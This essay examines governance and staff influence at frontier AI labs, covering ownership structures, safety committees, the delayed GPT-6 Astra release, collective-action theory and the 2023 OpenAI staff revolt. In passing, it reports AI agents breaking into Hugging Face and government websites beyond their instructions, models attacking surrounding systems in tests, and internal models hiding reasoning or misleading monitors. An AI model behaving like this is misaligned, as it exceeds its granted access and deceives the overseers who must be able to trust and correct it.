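Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026. Its seven co-founders jointly own Founder LLC, which holds a single Class F share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. Each founder has one vote on how to use that share, so any four of them can outvote everyone who bought shares on the stock market. Those buyers hold Class A shares, which together carry the other 49.9%. The founders also own about 1.7 billion Class A shares, counting some options, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*.

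This majority elects only a minority of the directors. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects and removes the rest. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company, and its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, works in global health. The trust cannot directly dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. It would have to install directors willing to do so. In TheWrap's 2023 article *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*, an Anthropic spokesperson said the trust could not remove any employee. The trustees can therefore change the company's direction over months, but they are poorly placed to stop a particular launch.

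Anthropic's employees, other than the co-founders, have their own class of shares, Class E, which carries votes on limited matters and no claim on the company's profits. Employees who also own Class A stock share the 49.9% with every other investor.

Anthropic's seven co-founders, several of whom are researchers, left OpenAI together. They are the clearest example of technical staff with decision rights over strategy. They got those rights by starting a company, much as Hart and Moore's theory of ownership would suggest, and the researchers they have since hired did not get them. Anthropic called the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" in its filing, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

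Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee. In October its members were Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Neither is an AI researcher, so they depend on what staff and executives tell them. The board may therefore hear staff concerns, provided that staff reports reach it unedited.

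### OpenAI's Foundation and committees

The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit, appoints the company's directors and can replace them. When OpenAI took this form in October 2025, the Foundation owned about 26% of the company, Microsoft owned about 27%, and other investors and current and former employees owned the remaining 47%. Later share sales have probably reduced all these stakes, but the Foundation's power to choose the board comes from special rights rather than the size of its stake. OpenAI's employees don't have much say in who runs the company, even though they own a valuable part of it.

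The Foundation also has a four-person Safety and Security Committee, chaired by Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. According to *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025), the committee can halt a release it finds unsafe. Kolter described a weaker power, to "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". The difference would matter if executives refused a request. Kolter declined to say whether the committee had ever held up a release, because its proceedings are confidential.

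The attorneys general of California and Delaware made Kolter's oversight part of the agreements that let OpenAI restructure in 2025. OpenAI promised that safety decisions would come before financial ones. Kolter sits on the Foundation's board rather than the company's, but may attend all the company's board meetings. Altman left the safety committee in 2024, which observers saw as a step towards its independence. The committee's four members can't test a frontier model by themselves. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode and a sharp critic of OpenAI, was "cautiously optimistic", particularly if the committee could hire staff.

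At OpenAI, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group reviews test results under the Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for severe risks. The group makes recommendations, and the chief executive or a delegate decides. The first version of the framework, published in 2023, stated that leaders could decide without the group, so members couldn't block a release by failing to agree on their advice.

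| Step in a release | Who takes it | Can they stop the release? |
|---|---|---|
| Test the model and write up the results | Safety staff and outside experts | No, but a result can trigger a rule |
| Recommend | Safety Advisory Group | No |
| Decide | Chief executive or a delegate | Yes |
| Review the decision | Safety and Security Committee | Yes, according to O'Brien; Kolter spoke of requesting delays |
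| Reverse the decision | Board of directors | Yes |
| Replace the board | OpenAI Foundation | Only by choosing different directors |

### One release, from test to launch

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, after test results delayed it by about a month. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) first reported on 7 August that the company was holding the model back. At that point OpenAI had not established that Astra was "Critical" under its Preparedness Framework but could not rule it out, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Under the framework, a model is Critical if it can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help.

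Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into attacks. Testers worried that the tasks had leaked into its training data, so they built a new set from 20 serious, more recently published flaws. While working on these, Astra found two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then tested it on a hardened web browser and a hardened operating system. It broke out of the browser's protections and took full control of the operating system.

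On 1 September, OpenAI declared Astra Critical in *Path to Astra* (2026) and announced that it would release the model soon. The framework allows the release of a Critical model if its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and OpenAI judged that Astra's now did. In a test of attempts to trick the models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Another test gave the models a chance to attack the surrounding computer systems instead of doing their assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this 56% of the time with its usual safeguards off, and Astra never did.

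Staff had much influence over the first judgement, whether Astra was Critical, because the company had defined the term in advance and specialists ran the tests. The second judgement, whether the safeguards were sufficient, leaves far more to the discretion of whoever makes it. OpenAI published detailed test results but did not name the people who decided or disclose any objections they heard.

Executives can also rewrite the rules, so a safety rule that a company sets for itself gives staff influence only as long as executives keep it. In August OpenAI was revising the framework, much of which dated from 2023. In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause training if its models became too powerful for it to control, arguing that pausing alone might leave the field to less careful rivals. In mid-August, while OpenAI was delaying Astra, Anthropic announced that it did not need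 to pause its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report.

Governments can also intervene from outside the company. In June 2026 OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the US government's request, according to The News International's *OpenAI delays public launch of GPT-5.6 amid US government vetting*. The scheme set up by President Trump's executive order was formally voluntary, but OpenAI complied, while saying that such checks should not become permanent.

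### What staff do not know

Companies can keep staff out of a decision by not telling them about it. Google's silence over its Pentagon contract is an extreme case, but secrecy is routine in frontier labs. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had restricted discussion of new projects after fears of foreign spying. While OpenAI was developing its o1 model, staff could discuss it in shared offices only with colleagues whom managers had admitted to the project.

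Military work adds legal restrictions on what employees can see. Under US rules, a person can see classified information only with a security clearance and a "need to know", meaning a specific job-related reason. A DeepMind researcher without a clearance can't check how soldiers use Gemini on a classified network, even after the contract becomes public.

Safety can require secrecy too. When OpenAI concluded that Astra might be dangerous, it isolated the model more strictly and encrypted its saved copies, according to the system card, OpenAI's published report on the model's testing. Many staff who worry about AI would want this, since a thief could use a copy of Astra to attack other systems. But stricter isolation can also reduce the number of employees who can examine the model and find problems.

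Secrecy divides knowledge among staff. An evaluator may know how often a model misbehaves but not which customer is waiting for it, and a salesperson may know the contract but not the test results. Usually only senior executives see both. In the earlier invented example, researchers controlled 2.5% of decisions on a defence contract. If secrecy cut their chance of judging the contract from one in two to one in ten, their share would fall to 0.5%.

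### Promises and posts that executives control

Senior scientists know much more than most staff and can speak directly to the chief executive, but they can still lose arguments, funding or their jobs.

In July 2023 OpenAI promised its Superalignment team 20% of its secured computing power over four years. The team had powerful sponsors. Jan Leike led it with Ilya Sutskever, who was a co-founder of OpenAI, its chief scientist and a member of its board. In November 2023 Sutskever joined the vote to dismiss chief executive Sam Altman, and he lost his board seat when Altman returned. In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike both resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its work to other research groups.

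Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Altman replied, "we have a lot more to do; we are committed to doing it", according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. He conceded the general criticism but did not settle what had happened to the promised 20%. The promise set no amount for any particular year, so the company could postpone delivery without clearly breaking its word, and nobody outside OpenAI had the right to enforce it. The 2025 agreements with the attorneys general are stronger in this respect because state officials can enforce them.

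Yann LeCun lost an argument about research at Meta. He had founded the company's long-term AI laboratory in 2013 and shared the 2018 Turing Award, a top prize in computing. He argued in public that language models, the technology behind chatbots, would not reach human-level intelligence, and he wanted to build "world models", which learn how the physical world behaves. In 2025 Zuckerberg invested heavily in language models through Alexandr Wang's superintelligence laboratory. LeCun announced in November that he was leaving to start a company that would work on world models.

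Neither side called LeCun's departure a dismissal, and his announcement was friendly to Meta. But in a Financial Times interview two months later, he criticised Wang's lack of research experience and the new team's faith in language models. This is only his side of the dispute. Still, Meta had clearly chosen a direction that its most famous scientist thought was wrong, and he had to leave to pursue his own.

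The case of Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind and ran it until August 2026, is harder to interpret. He gave up the title of chief executive to become chairman, telling staff this would give him "time and space to focus on the big picture". Pichai did not appoint a new chief executive, and DeepMind's chief technology officer, Koray Kavukcuoglu, took over daily operations, reporting directly to Pichai. Minutes later, news broke that Jeff Dean was leaving the company.

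Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that power was moving from London to Google's headquarters in California, and one said reporting lines had been shifting away from Hassabis for some time. They linked the change to poor results. Google had missed three release dates for Gemini 3.5 Pro and fallen behind its rivals in coding. Staff also complained that Hassabis was rarely visible, unlike Brin, who had come out of retirement to work on the models. Google rejected much of this. A spokesperson said Hassabis had an expanded role in science and strategy and was often in the London office, and that DeepMind would keep its own leadership and freedom over research.

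There is no public evidence that Hassabis lost the post because he disagreed with Pichai over what to build or sell. But his position depended on Google, because it had bought DeepMind in 2014. Brin, whom staff praised for his hands-on work in the same laboratory, has a quarter of the votes at Alphabet.

### Influence through safety work

Staff have had more influence when a safety process already gave them a part in the decision. In July 2026 OpenAI let a limited number of employees use a model that could work on a task for a long time. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that they saw kinds of failure the company's tests had missed, and that OpenAI paused access and wrote new tests from those failures. That month, OpenAI's AI agents also broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test. OpenAI then stopped some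 of its most advanced training for two weeks and held back certain larger runs for longer, restarting the largest on 28 August.

The new security rules applied to OpenAI's own researchers. Amelia Glaese, the company's vice-president of research and safety, told reporters that people could not proceed with their work until it met the requirements, for "as long as it takes", according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. OpenAI moved safety and alignment research into the approved computing environments first, which gave safety researchers priority over the rest of the company for a scarce resource. The Superalignment team had been promised such priority in 2023 on a far larger scale, but this time the company needed the safety researchers' work before it could restart everything else.

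In the clearest case, OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra at the end of September because of concerns its researchers had raised, according to *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The week before, OpenAI had also paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by getting into government websites.

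The researchers probably influenced the decision, but executives already had reasons to delay. Altman had publicly called for the industry to slow down, and the announcement came the day before AI executives, under pressure over the misuse of their models, were due to meet President Trump. The delay also did OpenAI little harm, since it released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. Nobody knows what would have happened if the same researchers had objected to a model that a rival was about to beat.

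By then OpenAI had described its system in full in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November. The system divides a model's life into research, internal use and public release, with safety checks at each stage. OpenAI also tests a model's alignment, meaning how reliably it keeps to what people intend, before employees may use it. This test is "blocking", so employees can't use a model that fails until the company has dealt with the problem.

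Six days later, Axios cited more than two dozen anonymous sources in reporting that many staff at OpenAI and Anthropic doubted their most advanced internal models could ever be safely released. Some internal models had hidden their reasoning or given misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them, according to International Business Times UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. Some sources thought researchers could fix these problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. According to Daily Sabah, staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Some feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety.

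Neither company accepted that fear in its reply. OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic answered that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that it might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us". Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports that Anthropic had already delayed the start of training for a recent model to strengthen security. Wright (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders*, noted that after Anthropic's stock-market listing, Amodei had promised that the company would take as long as necessary to be confident in its models' safety. Wright was sceptical because both companies had kept training more powerful models.

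The two sides agree that a lab should sometimes wait. They disagree about how much evidence is enough and who should judge it, and the second question is becoming harder to answer with tests. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in September that models were becoming so aware of their situation that they would increasingly seem aligned even when they were not. If Selsam is right, a dangerous model may pass its tests. An employee who distrusts it will then have only a professional opinion, which executives can weigh against others. Staff have had most influence through test results, so they stand to lose much of it as the tests become less reliable.

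### The case for executive control

Defenders of executive control usually start with accountability. Directors owe legal duties to the company and can lose their seats, and regulators know whom to pursue when something goes wrong. If a majority of engineers forced a company to release a dangerous model or withhold a useful one, nobody could remove them from office. Companies also need a single direction. Training a frontier model ties up a large share of a lab's chips for months, and the lab can't give those chips to two teams with opposite plans. The engineers who blamed Gemini's delays on not putting coding first were in effect asking for firmer priorities from the top.

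Staff also disagree with one another. The Axios sources could not agree on whether to stop training, so either decision would go against some of them. Employees aren't neutral either, since they chose to work in AI and many own shares whose value depends on the next release. When OpenAI's staff fought to bring back Altman in 2023, they were also protecting the value of their shares. Outsiders who want AI to develop slowly can't assume that a staff vote would go their way.

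The economist Kenneth Arrow argued in *The Limits of Organization* (1974) that organisations need authority because it takes a lot of time and effort for everyone to gather all the information and agree on each decision. But people in authority make mistakes, so someone has to be able to correct them. If that person reviews every decision, they become the new authority, and the organisation no longer saves that time and effort. Arrow thought review could still work if it was occasional and reserved for serious errors.

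The accountability argument is weakest at companies with super-voting shares. Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18bn to settle concerns over children's safety, after years of resisting shareholders who had tried to raise the subject at its annual meetings. Those shareholders could not have replaced Zuckerberg before or after the harm. Alphabet's investors likewise cannot outvote Page and Brin. The legal duties remain, but the business judgment rule makes them hard to enforce, and a lawsuit comes too late once a model has caused serious damage.

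Disagreement among staff is a good reason not to put every contract to a vote, but a much weaker reason to deny staff any decision rights. A company could let its evaluators stop a release when a model fails a test agreed beforehand, and let the chief executive overrule them only in writing, with a copy to the board. One person would still be responsible for the decision, and the directors wouldn't have to rely on that person to tell them about the objection. This fits Arrow's idea of occasional review, since it would apply only to failed tests. A flawed test might sometimes delay a release by a few days.

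OpenAI's blocking test before internal use already has part of this design. But executives wrote the rule and can withdraw it, as Anthropic's executives withdrew their promise to pause. A rule would be much harder to withdraw if it were part of an agreement with a state attorney general, like the one that protects Kolter's committee.

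## Acting together: why it is hard, and how OpenAI's staff did it in 2023

A board might let its evaluators stop a release if it feared losing its researchers, but the risk of losing one researcher is seldom enough. In the bargaining example, it took fourteen people to outweigh a single contract, and even fourteen are hard to gather when each would rather someone else took the risk.

### Why each person leaves it to the others

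A free-rider problem arises when a group would gain from something its members must produce together, but each member has a reason to leave the work to the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* lists three conditions that encourage it: each member's benefit depends mainly on how much the others contribute, each member loses more by contributing than they gain from their own contribution, and one person's choice hardly affects what the others do.

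Suppose 200 engineers would each pay $1m to see their company drop a military contract. If they all signed a letter threatening to resign, the company would give in. An engineer deciding alone may estimate that her signature raises the chance of success by one percentage point, which makes signing worth $10,000 to her. But signing could lose her a promotion, or a job worth millions, and if the others succeed without her, she gets what she wanted without taking that risk. If all 200 reason this way, nobody signs.

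David Hume observed in 1739 that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they share, because each knows that the project will fail if he shirks, but a thousand people can't, because each looks for an excuse to leave the work to the rest. The economist Mancur Olson developed this into a general theory in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), arguing that small, close-knit groups tend to get their way over large, loose ones. Large groups can recruit by attaching private benefits to membership, such as a union's cheaper insurance, but the organisers of a staff letter have no such benefits to offer. Some people also hold back, even when contributing would benefit them, because they hate to feel like a "sucker" whose effort others exploit.

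One advantage of a joint threat to resign is that the organisers can make it conditional. They can collect names privately and promise to send the letter only if, say, 300 people sign, so early signers risk little if the plan falls short. If the company refuses, the free-rider problem returns, because each signatory would prefer the others to resign first. Executives who understand this may decide to wait.

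### Thresholds

Whether people act also depends on how many others have acted. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, defined a person's threshold as the number or proportion of others who must act before that person does, the point at which the benefits of joining begin to exceed the drawbacks. He expected teachers without tenure, for example, to have higher thresholds for striking than teachers with it.

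The standard example is a crowd of 100 people, each with a different threshold from 0 to 99. A person's threshold is the number of others who must be rioting before they join. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins, then the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 is replaced by someone with threshold 2, the first person still breaks the window, but nobody joins. A newspaper would blame a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker in the second, although 99 of the 100 people are the same.

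Granovetter's general rule needs only one equation. Let F(x) be the share of the crowd whose threshold is x or lower, and r(t) the share taking part at time t. Then:

r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

In a threshold model, each person acts once enough others have. Participation stops growing when the share of people whose thresholds have been met equals the share already acting. The result can be very sensitive to how thresholds vary. If thresholds in a group of 100 follow a bell curve with an average of 25, about 4 people act when the standard deviation is 12, and nearly everyone acts when it is 13.

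The same reasoning applies to a letter threatening resignation. A letter with one signature may come from a company where 99 other people would have signed if they had first seen enough other names, so executives can't safely treat silence as approval. Order matters too, because a respected researcher who signs second can draw more signatures than ten colleagues who sign much later. People can respond only to names they see, so a lab that keeps its teams apart may also keep a protest from spreading between them.

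Protest is probably less fragile than the one-person gap suggests. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) simulated people who usually followed their thresholds but sometimes acted too early or too late. A little of this randomness made cascades much less likely to stall over a small gap, especially in large groups. It could even start a cascade when nobody had been ready to go first. In a company of several thousand people, somebody will probably sign on impulse. The simulations did not cover threats to resign, though, where signing on impulse could cost someone a lot of money.

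### What raises thresholds in AI companies

Unvested shares are the most obvious restraint. In 2023 OpenAI's equity packages were worth about $2m over four years, on top of base salaries that typically started at $300,000, according to Best of AI's summary of Business Insider's reporting. If those shares vested evenly, an employee who left after one year would have given up $1.5m. Awards have since grown much larger.

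Vested shares can also discourage people from challenging their company. Employees of a private company can usually sell shares only when the company arranges or permits a sale, so much of their wealth may depend on its goodwill and reputation, even after they leave. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI employee, held much of their life savings in the company's equity when twelve former staff filed a court brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against it. Markov no longer had a job at OpenAI to lose, but signed the brief despite telling Fortune (2025) that a win for Musk would cost them a lot of money.

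A stock-market listing first strengthens this restraint and later weakens it. Before a listing, a public quarrel could lower the price of everybody's shares. After it, employees commonly have to wait up to six months to sell. Once they can sell, many will be rich enough to leave without much worry. Anthropic listed in November 2026, so if the usual terms apply, its staff may find it easier to threaten resignation in the second half of 2027 than they do now. OpenAI was preparing for a listing by May 2026, according to Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week*.

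Immigration rules affect some staff far more than others. An engineer on an H-1B, the main US visa for skilled workers, generally has up to 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country. A rival company can remove this obstacle by becoming the new sponsor. Jones (2023) reported in *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent* that during the November 2023 crisis, Salesforce offered to match the pay of OpenAI researchers and made an offer to those on US visas.

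Disagreement among colleagues limits what they can demand in a joint letter. If a letter contains three unrelated demands and 70% of staff support each one, only about 34% will support all three. Staff who agree that a company is reckless may still disagree about whether it should stop training, publish more, or refuse military customers.

Loyalty to a company's mission has a similar effect. The former employees who filed the 2025 brief said OpenAI's commitment to benefit all of humanity was central to their decision to join, according to The Decoder. An employee who believes in such a mission may see leaving as a loss to the world as well as to themselves.

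### The less careful replacement

Some staff say they have a moral reason to stay, because somebody less careful would take their job and the technology would become more dangerous. They assume that the company could find someone as skilled as them but not as careful.

Suppose a researcher's work adds 10 units of risk and the researcher's caution removes 3, leaving 7. An equally productive but careless replacement would add 10, so the researcher reduces risk by staying. But a careless replacement who was only 60% as productive would add 6, so the world would be slightly safer if the researcher left. In this example, the break-even point is a replacement who is 70% as productive. A company that pays millions because good researchers are scarce may well struggle to find someone more productive than that, at least quickly.

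The argument is stronger for safety staff. An evaluator whose work adds almost no risk and catches many faults is worth keeping even if the company could fill the post immediately. The argument also requires the cautious person to have some influence, because caution makes little difference when executives decide on a release without asking, or overrule the person who advised against it. In 2026, the replacement may be an AI agent, and how careful it is will depend on how the company trained it.

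A researcher may be right that leaving alone would change nothing, but that reasoning doesn't apply to a group. A lab can replace one researcher, but it could not replace 700 in a month. If all 700 stay for that reason, they lose the chance to change a great deal by leaving together. Whether a particular person should resign also depends on what outsiders would learn from a public resignation.

### Five days in November 2023

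OpenAI's staff overcame these obstacles in one weekend. Many of the details come from documents and testimony in Musk's lawsuit, which accused the company of abandoning its non-profit mission. In May 2026 jurors found that Musk had sued too late (The American Lawyer, *Litigators of the Week*, 2026), so the verdict did not settle whose account of the crisis was right.

In 2023 a non-profit board controlled OpenAI. Four of its members decided to dismiss Altman: Sutskever, the chief scientist, and three outside directors, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. Sutskever had been considering the matter for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*, and had sent the outside directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying. Much of its evidence came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. On Thursday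 16 November the four directors signed the dismissal and made Murati interim chief executive.

At noon Pacific time on Friday, the board told Altman he was fired and immediately published a short statement saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board also removed Brockman, the company's president, as a director, and he resigned within hours. By that night, Jakub Pachocki, the head of research, and several other researchers had resigned too. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wrote that a "whole horde" of employees had told Altman and Brockman they would also resign, according to emails that GeekWire found in the court filings. Sutskever later testified that he had not expected staff to feel strongly either way.

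Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor but had no seat on its board, and it learned of Altman's dismissal minutes before he did. By Saturday evening its lawyers had drawn up a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., that could employ Altman and whoever came with him. Microsoft estimated that absorbing the whole team would cost roughly $25bn, including compensation for unvested shares. That averages about $32m for each of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, although senior staff would have received far more.

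That night most OpenAI employees, including Murati, publicly supported Altman and Brockman, many by posting heart symbols. SemiAnalysis called it "the night of a hundred hearts". Posting a heart carried little risk, and it let employees see how many colleagues felt the same way before anyone had to promise to quit.

On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, then announced that Microsoft was ready to hire Altman and his colleagues. In the staff letter, which appeared before 6 a.m. on Monday, the signatories demanded that the board bring back Altman and Brockman, appoint Bret Taylor and Will Hurd as new independent directors, and resign. They wrote that they might otherwise leave for Microsoft, and that Microsoft had assured them of jobs. The letter had 505 signatures when it became public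 and 700 by the afternoon, according to VentureBeat. The Decoder (2023) reported 730 that day, and the total eventually passed 750.

The board did not give way at once, and its members were prepared to find out whether staff would really quit, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). On Tuesday Altman negotiated over a new board and asked Microsoft's executives what they thought of the candidates. Late that night OpenAI announced that he would return as chief executive, with a board of Taylor, D'Angelo and former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers. Of the four directors who had voted to dismiss Altman, only D'Angelo stayed. Hurd did not get a seat, and Altman did not return to the board until 2024.

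### What the signatories knew

Most people who signed knew little more than the board's one-line explanation, and did not know how much their own executives had contributed to the dismissal. Murati was the first signatory, and the letter criticised the board for replacing her as interim chief executive. Yet Toner testified that concerns raised by Murati and Sutskever had been a significant factor in the decision to dismiss Altman, and that Murati seemed uninterested in telling her team so. Toner said Murati had waited to see what would happen without realising how much she herself could influence the outcome.

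Murati's testimony allows a kinder reading. She stood by her criticisms of Altman but called them "completely management related". She could have held them and still thought that firing him would wreck the company. Still, several hundred people took her name at the top as a sign that the executive who knew Altman best thought the board was wrong. They might have hesitated if they had seen her screenshots in Sutskever's memo. Sutskever also signed, three days after helping to remove Altman.

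Altman knew about the letter before the public did. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) describes 78 text messages that he and Murati exchanged from Sunday night into Monday. He asked whether it was time to send the board the employees' letter. Murati replied that it "wouldn't matter", because the directors "don't care if everyone quits". But early on Monday, she told Scott that the board was close to resigning and that Sutskever had signed.

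Some employees later told Business Insider that they had felt pressure to sign, and Wccftech reported that a former employee called the plan to join Microsoft a bluff. Staff saw Microsoft as slow and bureaucratic, and some doubted its verbal promise to match their pay. These accounts are anonymous and come from people with reasons to play down the threat once it had worked, but the accounts fit the threshold model. Once 650 of 770 colleagues have signed, signing adds almost no risk, and others can easily notice who hasn't signed. The final total therefore overstates how many people would have resigned. The first hundred or so signatures are better evidence of conviction because those people signed before anybody knew the outcome.

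### Why the threat worked

The letter's demand was easy to understand, the board could meet it in a day, and everybody would know whether it had. A demand that OpenAI develop AI more carefully would have divided the staff and led to years of argument over whether the company had complied.

Microsoft's offer to match the pay of OpenAI's staff removed most of the usual financial loss from leaving. The team could move together and keep the same boss. Microsoft also had the chips to train large models and a licence to OpenAI's technology, two things that researchers normally lose when they leave. Fortune (2023) argued that Nadella's guarantee of jobs for all the staff forced the board to give in.

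The offer also put pressure on the directors. They had a duty to OpenAI's mission and no shares to protect, so financial loss alone might not have changed their minds. Sutskever testified that when executives warned them the company would be destroyed, Toner answered that this could be consistent with the mission. But if the staff moved to Microsoft, Altman would run the same team outside the board's control. By Monday, the board could no longer choose to run OpenAI without Altman, because the company might not have survived.

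Staff also had a financial reason to want Altman back. The investment firm Thrive Capital was leading a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at $86bn and was due to close in early December. Thrive had not yet sent the money, and Fortune (2023) called the deal "as good as dead" without him. South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits* reported that Thrive would go ahead if he returned. Some investors considered valuing their stakes at zero, apparently to pressure the board, and others explored legal action.

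The share sale alone does not explain why employees signed. Anyone who refused could have sold shares too, so Olson's theory would predict free riding. The low risk of signing probably made the difference, since Microsoft had offered staff jobs and hundreds of names were already visible. The sale does explain why so few people had a reason to oppose the letter.

### Employee power or the chief executive's

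The order of events supports the case for employee power. Altman, Nadella and the investors pressed the board all weekend, but on Sunday it appointed Shear. It gave way only after nearly the whole company had threatened to leave. On Friday, before Microsoft had made any offer, staff had already begun promising to resign. Without them, Microsoft RAI Inc. would have been an empty company. Nadella testified that the worst outcome would have been for these people to go to Microsoft's competitors, so even Microsoft, the richest participant, was acting partly out of fear of losing them.

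On the other reading, Altman used his employees' leverage to get his job back. He knew about the letter and discussed when to send it. Senior executives headed the list of signatures, and the signers threatened to go on working for him somewhere else. Junior employees can sign much more safely once their manager has, since nobody expects to be punished for agreeing with the person who sets their pay. The settlement fits this reading too. Altman and Microsoft's executives discussed candidates for the new board by text message, and Scott objected to Diane Greene with a "strong, strong no". GeekWire reports that Nadella opposed Greene because of ties to a competitor, though he also testified that Altman had started the discussion and that the board was free to ignore his views. No public evidence shows that the staff had a comparable say.

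Both accounts are partly right, but the second is a better guide to later disputes. Only the employees could have made the threat. Altman and Microsoft supplied nearly everything that staff usually lack when they try to organise one: leadership, jobs to go to and protection from retaliation. Staff who oppose their chief executive have to find these themselves, and they can expect investors to side against them. The people who signed in 2023 did not ask for a permanent role in OpenAI's decisions or get one. Employees made no comparable threat when the company dissolved the Superalignment team six months later.

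## Open letters and internal protest: which demands companies grant

In most staff campaigns, a few people write a letter, collect signatures, and send it to the chief executive or publish it. Unlike the OpenAI employees who threatened to quit in 2023, the signers don't say they will leave, so a company can ignore the letter without immediate consequences, as Google did in April 2026. Even so, companies have changed what they did after some of these campaigns.

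### How a letter puts pressure on a company

A letter shows executives how many people object and how senior they are, though executives who read the internal message boards may know most of this already. The risk to the company comes from what signatories, recruits, customers or politicians might do next, rather than from the letter itself.

Departures are the most direct cost, but the number of signatures is a poor guide to how many there will be. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, of whom 50 would resign over a contract. If signing is safe, all 50 sign, along with 40% of the other 950, for a total of 430 signatures. If signers risk losing their jobs, perhaps only 4% of the others join the 50, for a total of 88. In both cases, 50 people would resign. At the $15m per departure in the earlier bargaining example, their resignations would cost the company $750m, far more than the contract's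 $200m value.

The executives can't tell which 50 people mean it. If they guess that one signatory in a hundred will leave, they will expect about four departures from the longer letter and one from the shorter, and will sign the contract. Signing a risky letter makes the threat easier to believe because it shows that the signatories care. Most letters from AI staff have carried less risk than that.

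Senior employees' signatures on an open letter carry more weight because losing those employees would hurt the company more. But they can usually talk to executives directly, so their signatures may matter most for encouraging colleagues to sign.

A letter can also put off people who don't work at the company yet. Amodei describes similar pressure from recruits in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). When recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Amodei is praising his own firm's strategy and names no company that changed. Still, a rival can count the candidates it loses for the same reason, and most letters offer no such evidence of a loss.

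Publicity hurts a company only if outsiders act on it, for example if a customer cancels, a legislator drafts a bill, or a regulator asks questions. Journalists can also change a demand when they report it, as happened with the most widely signed letter of 2026.

### A letter that executives signed too

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading American labs published *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that the companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They asked the US government to back international work on "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. The non-profits Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI helped organise the statement, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international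 coordination to pace automated research*.

The signatories wanted governments to be able to slow AI development later. Nolan (2026) pointed out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they did not ask any company to slow down now. An AI policy specialist who had spoken to many of them told Nolan that they did not want a pause.

The GitHub user akrolsmir saved a copy of the list (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026) on the day of publication. It had 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. thezvi's blog post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes Andrew Trask's estimate of the share of each workforce that had signed by that evening, when the counts were slightly higher.

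| Employer | Signatories in the saved copy | Estimated share of staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 3.3% |
| Google | 191 | 1.9% |
| Meta | 62 | No estimate |
| Others | 18 | No estimate |

Trask took the staff numbers from LinkedIn, so the shares are rough. Google's share is probably too high, because it counts signatories from all of Google but divides them by a workforce about the size of its AI division. The letter had 1,324 signatories by the time Willison wrote about it.

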